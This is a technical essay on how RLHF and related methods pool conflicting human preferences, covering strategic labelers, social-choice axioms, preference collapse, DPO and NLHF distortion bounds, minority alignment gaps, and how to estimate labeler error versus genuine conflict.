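In every cell of the table, one group would do better by switching strategy. So if teachers know how the fit works and care about the result, their answers may reflect their guesses about each other more than their views of the gaits. Group B's lie raises mean utility from 0.6 to 0.8, but group A's lie can produce the slow gait, which has the lowest mean utility of the three.

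A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to game a chatbot's training, and one liar in a large pool changes almost nothing. In the gait example, more than half of group B has to lie before the medium gait wins. The risk is greater when a few people supply most of the comparisons, as they did early in Anthropic's project, or when the feedback comes from users with a stake in the answers.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether better methods could remove the incentive to misreport preferences. They call a method *strategyproof* if no labeler can expect to get a policy they like better by answering as though they had different preferences, whatever the other labelers do. They show that two methods built for diverse preferences fail this test, so knowing who the teachers are and modelling their differences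 is not enough to make them answer honestly. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to help the worst-served group, and Pessimistic Social Welfare is meant to achieve high mean utility. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single labeler who disagrees with everyone else can ruin the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that affects no one's utility.

A strategyproof method, which gives labelers no reason to misreport their preferences, can serve them very poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, such a method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable mean utility, even with unlimited data. For a team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%. The proof treats the learned policy as the outcome of an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. It shows that a strategyproof method has to either always follow the same labeler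 or act like a run-off between two options fixed in advance. That labeler may want the opposite of what the other 39 want, and the two fixed options may be ones that nobody likes. This is a worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

They therefore settle for a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error for each. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because a labeler whose weight is already above it can't raise it by reporting a higher one.

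With d features, n comparisons per labeler and k labelers, their bounds are

$$\text{gain from lying} \le \tilde O\big(\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}\big), \qquad \text{loss in mean utility} \le \tilde O\big(\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}\big)$$

where κᵢ and κ* are smaller when the labelers' comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term of the loss shrinks as labelers join, but the second grows unless n increases faster than k². Doubling the number of labelers means asking each of them for about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term where it was.

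The bounds also require that policies can reach every combination of average feature values within a box, so that raising one feature never forces another down. Medians also serve minorities badly. If labelers split into camps of 60% and 40%, the median weight on every feature is the larger camp's, whatever the smaller camp reports. Other researchers pay labelers in ways that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

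### When every teacher agrees

*Unanimity*, also called Pareto optimality, requires the reward model to score x above y if every teacher prefers x to y. *Majority consistency* requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority of teachers on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

A pooled fit that can give every response any score satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, x beats y directly and does at least as well as y against every third option, so x has the higher Borda count. But the fit violates majority consistency, as the example with options a, b and c showed.

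Unanimity is no longer guaranteed when the responses' scores can't be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof mentioned earlier for linear rewards, where each response has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The features might be the output of a language model whose parameters stay frozen while the developer fits only a final layer. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry then violates both requirements on some datasets, even when it has every teacher's complete ranking. So does every other fit that minimises a convex loss on the score gaps, except for degenerate losses that an all-zero reward would minimise.

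We can apply their construction to the gait example. Each gait has two features, its speed (measured from that of the slow gait) and its posture (how upright the robot stands). Group A's utility is 0.2 × speed + 0.6 × posture, and group B's is 1 − 0.8 × speed + 0.6 × posture. These formulas reproduce the utilities of the three original gaits. We then add a near-copy of each gait. The copies of fast and medium are 0.1 slower than the originals and otherwise the same. The copy of slow is 0.1 slower and 0.05 more upright.

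| | Speed | Posture | Utility to A (60%) | Utility to B (40%) | Pooled linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of slow | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.11 | −0.02 |

Both groups prefer the copy to the original slow gait. Group A likes the better posture more than it minds the lost speed, and group B likes both changes. The pooled model still ranks the copy lower.

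The pooled ranking overrides the teachers because its weights are wrong, at about 0.22 for speed and 0.09 for posture. As the copies get closer to the originals, the weights approach 0.27 and zero. Yet posture is the one thing the groups agree about, and both value it at 0.6. This agreement doesn't show up in the comparisons. Fast and medium have the same posture, and fast wins 60% of the time. Medium is faster than slow and has much better posture, but it also wins only 60% of the time. Better posture doesn't seem to win any extra comparisons, so the fit gives it almost no weight.

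The unanimous choice between the two slow gaits contains the missing information, but it has very little effect on the fitted weights. The gaits' features are so similar that their scores will be close under any reasonable weights. Ranking the pair wrongly adds only 0.009 to the loss compared with giving each gait even odds, while ranking it correctly would mean moving the weights away from values that fit the other fourteen pairs well. If each gait had its own independent score, the model could raise the copy above the original without changing any other score.

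(The original proof gives the teachers different weights. One set doesn't produce the ranking assigned to it, a slip that Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note can be corrected. The theorem stands.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a single near-copy is enough to reverse a unanimous preference, and explain how conflict contributes. If all teachers agreed, the fit could keep increasing the weights until even the smallest unanimous preference produced a clear gap in scores. When 40% of teachers disagree on most pairs, large gaps increase the loss, which limits the size of the weights. Pairs that are common, or whose features differ a lot, then have the most influence on the weights. An explicit cap on the weights can cause the same reversal with only one teacher.

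### Rules that respect unanimity

One fix, which many developers already use, is to reduce each pair to its majority winner before fitting. Ge and colleagues show that this achieves majority consistency for linear rewards but not unanimity. No rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity for linear rewards, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

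The rule they propose instead is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority vote. The rule goes through the options from the highest score down and gives first place to the first one that some linear reward could rank top while respecting every unanimous preference. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. Each check is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The rule satisfies both requirements, and moving a winning option up in somebody's ranking never makes it lose.

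With the six gaits, the rule returns group A's ranking. That puts the copy of slow above slow, as everyone wants, but the fast gait still ranks first, though it is worth nothing to 40% of teachers. Unanimity is a minimal requirement, and a method can meet it while following only the larger group's preferences.

Applying the rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which option each majority prefers, but real datasets often have only one label per pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples, or first fitting a ranking for each person, which requires a record of who gave each label. They present their work as a way to compare methods and don't claim to outperform existing ones.

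Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fit and change the data. Think of each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They prove that if the arrows point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, the linear fit satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. (At least two teachers must have different priorities.) For Bradley–Terry the reason is short. With such data, and teachers who make no errors, the fitted weights θ point in the direction

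$$\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i w_i\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where vᵢ lists teacher i's weights on the features, ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of that list as a vector, and wᵢ is the teacher's share of the data. If a change in features is an improvement by every teacher's weights, it is also an improvement by their average.

In the gait example, the weights for speed and posture are in the ratio −0.13 to 0.81. This ranks medium first, fast second and slow last, the same order as their mean utilities. The ranking violates majority consistency, because 60% of teachers prefer fast to medium. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such violations can occur even with ideal data, but doubt that they matter. A rule that satisfied majority consistency here would have to switch abruptly from one group's ranking to the other's as a group's share passed 50%.

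Data like this is hard to get. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, but covering the directions equally would need heavy reweighting or new comparisons, for example between a fast, crouching robot and a slow, upright one. Some of those robots may not exist. The result also depends on the units of the features, because changing the unit of speed changes the directions of the arrows.

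Nasipuri and colleagues give each response a linear reward plus an individual correction, then find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles. A solution always exists, whereas the rule of Ge and colleagues returns nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. But the corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so a new response gets only the linear reward. A second version therefore also penalises the linear reward for each pair whose preference it fails to satisfy.

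They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. For each question in the data, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, and a language model turned every statement into 768 features. The table gives the share of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
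|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Corrections plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, but Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting. With 768 adjustable weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a method that directly targets those pairs should do well on them. These figures don't measure how it ranks new statements, which is what matters for training a policy. The Bradley–Terry row suggests that unanimous preferences do get reversed outside specially built examples, though only about once in 45 unanimous pairs here.

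### Larger reward models

Developers of large reward models usually train the whole network, including the part that produces the features, so Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a special case that is convenient to analyze. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail in more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

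But the size of their counterexamples grows with the model. For polynomials of degree 10, the proof uses 112 carefully placed options. For a hidden layer of 2 units it uses 27, and for one of 1,000 units about 1.5 billion. A large network might still fail with fewer options, because a smaller counterexample might exist and ordinary training may stop well short of the best fit. But the proofs give no reason to expect frequent reversals when a network has far more parameters than there are comparisons. Such a network can come close to giving each training response its own score, in which case the Borda theorem applies and unanimity holds on the training data. This guarantee doesn't extend to responses the network hasn't seen, whose scores depend on how it generalises.

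A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problems of duplicate responses, preference cycles and lying teachers, because all three occur even when the model can score each response independently. If anything, bigger models match Borda's rule more closely.

A developer can measure the failure of unanimity by keeping some pairs on which several labelers all agreed out of the training data, then counting how often the reward model reverses the labelers' ranking. Some reversals will come from ordinary prediction error, so it helps to compare the count with that of a reward model of the same size trained on an equal amount of data from people who share a goal.

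## Training a policy on the pooled reward

A reward model scores responses, and the policy trained on it determines how often people get each one. Training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. In the gait example, the pooled model scores the fast gait at 0.27, the medium gait at 0 and the slow gait at −0.27. These gaps are so small that the model's predictions for single comparisons are only slightly better than chance, but a robot trained on these scores can end up walking fast almost every time.

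### How training enlarges a small lead

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy that maximises the training objective is

$$\pi_r(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Since only the ratio r/λ matters, halving λ has the same effect as doubling every reward.

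Suppose the robot starts out using each gait a third of the time. The last three columns use the utilities from the original example.

| | Fast | Medium | Slow | Utility to A (60%) | Utility to B (40%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| λ = 1 | 43% | 33% | 25% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| λ = 0.1 | 93% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

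At λ = 0.1, training has raised mean utility by only 0.01, while group B has lost nearly all of its utility. A robot that always used the medium gait would have given both groups a utility of 0.8.

The formula describes the end point of training, but real runs may stop well short of it. With Anthropic's early λ of 0.001, a lead of 0.27 would become odds of e²⁷⁰ to 1, which no training run reaches.

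### Preference collapse

With only two responses, the trained policy depends directly on the win rate. If a share p of the comparisons favours x and the starting policy is even, the policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(y)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, the policy gives x as often as people choose it. At λ = 0.1, it gives the response preferred by a 60% majority 98% of the time. At λ = 0.01, a 51% majority is enough to produce the same result. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect and describes it as raising population preferences "to the 10th or 100th power". It also makes the model's writing less varied. If 51% of labelers prefer "big" to "large" in some sentence, the model will write "big" 98% of the time at λ = 0.01, even though hardly anyone cares which word it uses.

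*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) introduced the term *preference collapse* for training that nearly erases a minority's preference. It traces the problem to the starting policy, which can cause collapse even at λ = 1. If the starting policy gives y 99% of the time and 60% of people prefer x, the trained policy gives x only 1.5% of the time, so in this case the majority's preference is nearly erased. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't fix this. The paper reports collapse in experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, both small by today's standards.

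Collapse is desirable when the minority of labelers is mistaken. If 70% of labelers pick the correct dose of a medicine and 30% misread the leaflet, the policy should give the correct dose every time. Matching the labelers' proportions would mean giving the wrong dose to three patients in ten. Collapse does harm when the split reflects conflicting preferences, such as whether answers should be formal or chatty, because 30% of users then never get what they want.

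### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can't avoid the problem by skipping the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same formula for the trained policy, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x) - r(y) = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Every policy therefore implies a set of reward differences. DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss, then fits the policy directly to the merged comparisons. The loss is lowest when the implied reward differences match those a pooled reward model would have learned. With the gait comparisons, an even start and λ = 0.1, DPO also gives 93%, 6% and 0.4%.

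Gölz and colleagues show that this equivalence holds even when users have different utilities. The result assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, so in practice the two methods can give somewhat different results. A related method called IPO maximises the Borda count directly. If nothing keeps the policy near its starting point, all three methods choose the Borda winner.

### Some loss is unavoidable

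Gölz and colleagues measure how much mean utility a method can lose, in the worst case, when preferences conflict. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of the best achievable mean utility.

In this model, each user values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The number of users is unlimited, and each makes one comparison. Because values run from 0 to 1, β = 5 means that a user comparing the best possible option with the worst picks the worst 0.7% of the time.

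No method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\rho = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. To see why, imagine that 20% of users value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks a. The majority prefers the other options, but so weakly that it still picks a 38% of the time. Overall, a wins 50% of its comparisons. The other options are all alike, so they also win 50% against each other.

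Every comparison in the dataset is therefore equally likely to go either way, so the data can't identify option a. With a thousand options, a method has a one in a thousand chance of picking it. The method will almost certainly pick an option with a mean utility of 0.08, while option a has a mean utility of 0.2, about 2.5 times as much.

Several comparisons from each user would reveal the minority, since someone who chose a over b will probably also choose a over c, but this helps only if the method uses that pattern. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound still applies to any method that gives very little probability to an option that loses to every other option by majority vote. Pooled reward learning and Nash learning from human feedback both do this.

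The ratio depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities wouldn't change anyone's choices, but it would reduce the fast gait's shortfall from 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 to 1.8/1.6 = 1.13. A distortion bound is therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how dissatisfied users will be.

### What standard reward learning can lose

If nothing limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, it puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most ρ², or about 6.4 at β = 5. It always exceeds the unavoidable ρ, and for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice ρ.

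The square comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve's slope is 1/4 at zero, but its average slope between 0 and β is lower, about 0.1 at β = 5. The ratio of these two slopes is ρ, which measures how much a win rate can distort the relation between two mean utilities. A pooled model compares the option it ranks highest with the truly best option through their results against all the other options, so this error enters the proof twice.

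Limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point can make the outcome much worse, because the sizes of the reward gaps then matter as well as their order. Without a limit, any two reward functions that give the same response the highest reward lead to the same policy. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that with a KL penalty, even reward functions that agree on the whole ranking generally lead to different policies, and retuning the penalty weight λ doesn't always help.

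Gölz and colleagues construct a case where the loss grows exponentially with β. With β = 5, it looks like this:

| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the majority (97%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the minority (3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Share of comparisons with c that it wins | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Suppose c appears in the dataset about 150 times as often as either a or b. The reward model then learns about a and b almost entirely from their comparisons with c. Option b does slightly better in these because the minority loves it, so the model scores b above a. Option a beats b in 71% of direct comparisons, but those are too rare to change the result.

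The error would be harmless if the policy could choose c. But if the starting policy hardly ever produces c, the limit on how far training can move the policy from its starting point keeps c rare, and the policy effectively has to choose between a and b. It chooses b and gets a mean utility of 0.03 instead of 0.194, a factor of 6.5. At β = 10, the same kind of example gives a factor of 500. If the developer draws the two responses in each pair in a correlated way instead of independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

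These examples depend on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting policy produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch, and not disagreement alone, causes the exponential growth. It finds that when RLHF clips extreme rewards, its distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to βB, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the starting policy. If the two frequencies match, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

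The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. So developers are safer using comparisons of the starting policy's own responses than a public dataset of another model's responses. But a policy can do well on average across the population and still ignore a minority.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) also merges everyone's comparisons, but doesn't reduce them to one score per response. It uses the win rates themselves, which it estimates for every pair of responses. It then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat:

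$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random teacher prefers a response from π to one from π′, and both policies must stay within the same distance of π₀. This is a two-player game in which each player tries to produce the response people prefer. Both players have the same options, so the solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any allowed opponent. Voting theorists call the version without a distance limit *maximal lotteries*.

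Working with win rates fixes some of the problems with Borda's rule. If the majority preferences for the three gaits form a cycle, the Nash policy uses each gait a third of the time. In the original gait example, adding wobbly copies of the slow gait doesn't change the Nash policy, because the fast gait still beats every other gait 60–40.

NLHF also has the best possible distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds ρ, whatever the starting policy, the distance limit or the way the developer picked the pairs. The proof takes two steps. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the allowed policy that has the highest mean utility, which we can call π*. And the slopes of the logistic curve limit how often a policy can win when its mean utility is low:

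$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi_{\text{Nash}} \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar u(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - s\,\bar u(\pi^*)\right]$$

where ū is mean utility and s is the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. The bracket can't be negative, so π* is at most 1/(4s) times as good as the Nash policy, and 1/(4s) equals ρ. The error enters only once because the game includes a direct comparison with the best policy. A pooled reward model may have very little data on that comparison.

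| Distortion | No distance limit | With a distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least ρ | at least ρ |
| Pooled reward or DPO | more than ρ, at most ρ² | can grow exponentially with β |
| NLHF | ρ | ρ |

If users pick the worst option over the best in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and ρ is about 2.3. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst-case guarantee.

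The pooled reward can give better results than NLHF, even though NLHF has the better guarantee. If the gait teachers choose by the Bradley–Terry model and there is no distance limit, NLHF switches from the medium gait to the fast gait when β passes about 8, and the pooled model switches at about 9.7. Between those values, the pooled reward gives the medium gait, with a mean utility of 0.8, while NLHF gives the fast gait, with 0.6.

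### What the bound does not promise to minorities

If the teachers in the gait example make no errors, the Nash policy always walks fast, because 60% prefer the fast gait to each alternative, and group B gets nothing. Pooling win rates instead of scores still lets a fixed majority decide every time. The bound doesn't prevent this because it applies to the population average, and even that guarantee vanishes as β grows without limit.

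Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that a policy that collapses onto one response also loses the benefit of offering users a choice. In their setup, a model offers k responses and wins if the user prefers at least one of them to a rival model's single response. The best win rate anyone can guarantee is k/(k+1), which is 67% with two responses and 80% with four. NLHF is optimal for a single response, but in some cases its guarantee stays at about 50% however many responses it offers, because they are all nearly the same.

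To reach the optimal rate, a policy must sometimes produce each response that is the favourite of more than 1/(k+1) of users. With two responses (k = 2), the threshold is one third, so the policy must sometimes produce the slow gait, which is the favourite of 40%. Cai and Zheng obtain such a policy from a game with k+1 players, in which each player tries to beat the best of the other players' responses. But this only helps if users can choose between responses, and they can't if the robot has to pick one gait before anyone sees it walk.

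Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) also provide some evidence of how an average can hide losses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, they used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as the true utilities. For training, they simulated one comparison per person, always in favour of the higher-rated coffee. They then calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A group's distortion is the mean utility of its own best fixed policy divided by the mean utility it actually got. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group in each run, averaged over runs.

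| Policy | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee study, NLHF raised the population's mean utility but left several groups worse off than picking a coffee at random would have. In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the role of sixteen different people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Choosing an answer at random did badly, partly because two of the answers were wrong.

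As data accumulates, the group-dependent policy's distortion is guaranteed to approach at most ρ in every listed group, as well as in the whole population. The system has to know each user's groups both in training and in use. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at a tenth of the data and deliberately included some whose preferences differed from the average, so the gap between methods may be smaller for other groups. They didn't test an ordinary pooled reward model.

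### The alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues ask how far a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short for one particular group. Let r_g be the reward that fits group g's own choices, and let

$$F_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\,r_g(x)\,] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

be the training objective with that reward. The policy π_g maximises it. The group's *alignment gap* is the difference between F_g for its own best policy and F_g for the pooled one. For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, the theorem is

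$$F_g(\pi_g) - F_g(\pi_{\text{pool}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\nu}{64\,\lambda^2 C}\cdot\frac{\delta_g\,(1-w_g)}{R^2}$$

Here w_g is the group's share of the data, and δ_g measures how distinctive its choices are. With two groups, δ_g is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0 if they choose alike and 1 if they always make opposite choices. R is the maximum length of any response's feature vector, and ν measures how well the features distinguish responses. C is large when a policy gives some response a tiny probability. Like the bound on the pooled reward's parameters, this bound is largest for small, distinctive groups.

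The printed bound is stronger than its proof supports. The last step should square the whole bound on the parameters, δ_g(1 − w_g)/(4R), but squares only the 4R. Squaring the numerator too replaces δ_g(1 − w_g) with δ_g²(1 − w_g)², which is smaller. The factor 1/λ² is also misleading, because a low λ pushes some probabilities towards zero and makes C very large.

There is a more direct way to calculate the gap. From the formula for the trained policy, any policy π falls short of group g's best by exactly

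$$F_g(\pi_g) - F_g(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g)$$

This equation has no term for pooling. Every policy other than π_g leaves group g with a gap, so no single policy can close the gaps for two groups with different best policies. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for a single reward model, but it partly measures the loss from giving everyone the same policy. Their own method, which serves the worst-off group as well as it can, also produces a single policy and leaves a gap.

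The gait example shows how large each part can be. Each group's utilities serve as its reward, λ is 0.1, and the starting policy is uniform. The policy trained on mean utility has the smallest average gap of any single policy.

| Policy trained on | Gap for A (60%) | Gap for B (40%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 0.003 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Mean utility | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

On average, slightly over half of the gap would remain even under the best single policy, and pooling causes the rest. Group B's gap falls from 0.93 to 0.26, mostly because the robot now uses the medium gait 87% of the time.

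How much of the gap comes from sharing one policy depends on whether a good compromise exists. If the robot can only walk fast or slowly, the average gap is 0.39 under either reward, and about 98% of it comes from sharing one policy. Keeping the groups' rewards separate would then barely reduce the gap unless the robot could also behave differently for each group.

### Experiments with majorities and minorities

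Chakraborty and colleagues tested pooling on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, language models from 2019 and 2023. Their results show the effect in a controlled setting but are a poor guide to how large it is in current systems.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews and simulated two groups with different preferences. The majority supplied 80% of the preference data and preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated as more positive. The minority supplied the other 20% and preferred shorter texts. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons and used it to train the policy. The resulting model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A model trained with the researchers' max-min method wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

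These two groups hardly conflict. The majority didn't care about length, the minority didn't care about sentiment, and a short, positive review satisfies both. A single policy should therefore be able to serve both groups well, and the failure lies in the pooled reward or in how training used it. The paper also includes a small grid-world demonstration in which a vehicle delivers goods to two groups, and the max-min route served both.

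For Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the human annotators by following three pairs of opposed instructions. The pairs contrasted answers that a primary-school child could understand with answers that only a PhD student could, concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly answers with unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of majority to minority users in the training data.

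They measured the reward model's accuracy on the child–PhD pair, with the PhD group as the minority. They then trained policies for all three pairs and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 instructions with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The win rates below are averages over the three pairs.

| Training data | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Policy win rate, majority | Policy win rate, minority |
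|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Separate rewards, max-min policy | | | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Most of the loss in reward accuracy for the minority has already occurred when majority users outnumber minority users 2:1. At that ratio, the pooled model predicts the minority's preferences slightly worse than chance, and raising the ratio to 10:1 lowers accuracy by only another 7 points. The policies trained on unequal data were, on average, worse by the minority's standards than the model they started from.

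The reward accuracies also show that the groups were less opposed than their instructions suggest. If both groups had judged the same pairs and disagreed every time, their accuracies would add up to 100%. At 1:1 they add up to 137%, so the groups either judged different pairs or agreed on many of them.

The win rates are noisy, each with a standard error of about 7 percentage points over 50 instructions, but the minority's win rate was lower at 10:1 than at 1:1 for all three pairs. The max-min policy used a separate reward model for each of two groups, after a clustering step that had sorted every user correctly by its fourth round. It beat the original model for both groups on all three pairs. On one pair, it won 57.8% of the time when GPT-4 judged answers for friendliness and 55.6% when GPT-4 judged them for unfriendliness. One policy is unlikely to have become both friendlier and less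 friendly, so these win rates probably also reflect general answer quality or noise in GPT-4's judgements.

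## Telling conflicting goals from mistakes in the data

Researchers who simulate teachers know which disagreements come from conflicting goals, because they wrote the preferences themselves. A developer with a real dataset can see that some answers contradict others, but needs extra information to tell whether the contradictions come from mistakes or conflicting goals. The developer has to collect most of that information while the labelers are still working.

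### Collecting the right data

Every later check depends on a record of who gave each answer. A random code for each teacher is enough, but nobody can reconstruct the record once it is lost. Demographic data are a weak substitute. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

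Some pairs should go to several teachers, and some should also go back to the same teacher later, without notice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, and at least 15–20 items per person, with 20 or more other items in between. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. It also makes sense to swap the two responses the second time, so that somebody who always clicks on the left doesn't look consistent.

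Twenty repeats are too few to estimate one person's self-agreement precisely. If someone's true rate is 82%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. For the average across 40 teachers, it falls to about 1.4 points, which is good enough.

### Estimating error and conflict

Suppose teachers who see a pair twice give the same answer 82% of the time. Call an answer a mistake if it goes against the teacher's own considered preference, and let e be the chance of one. A teacher repeats an answer by being right both times or wrong both times, so the rate of self-agreement is

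$$s = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An error rate of 10% gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which matches.

If all teachers had the same goal, two of them would agree as often as one agrees with himself. Suppose they agree only 60% of the time. Let c be the chance that two randomly chosen teachers have opposed goals on a randomly chosen pair. When their goals are opposed, they give the same answer only if exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens 18% of the time. The rate of agreement between teachers is therefore

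$$b = (1-c)\,s + c\,(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{s-b}{2s-1} = \frac{0.82-0.60}{0.64} \approx 0.34$$

The gap would be explained if two teachers chosen at random had opposed goals on about 34% of pairs. That figure is the rate at which two teachers' goals conflict, not the size of a minority. If every pair splits the teachers in the same proportions, the split is 78 to 22. The teachers could also be split evenly on 69% of pairs and unanimous on the rest.

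The table shows the estimated c for other combinations.

| Self-agreement (implied error rate) | Teachers agree 70% | Teachers agree 65% | Teachers agree 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (17%) | 5% | 16% | 27% |
| 82% (10%) | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| 92% (4%) | 26% | 32% | 38% |

It is hard to tell conflicting goals from mistakes using the agreement rate between labelers unless labelers also repeat some of their own comparisons. OpenAI's early labelers agreed about 72% of the time. That rate fits a group whose members share the same goals but each make mistakes 17% of the time. It also fits a group that makes no mistakes but has opposed goals on 28% of comparisons.

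### Where the estimate can go wrong

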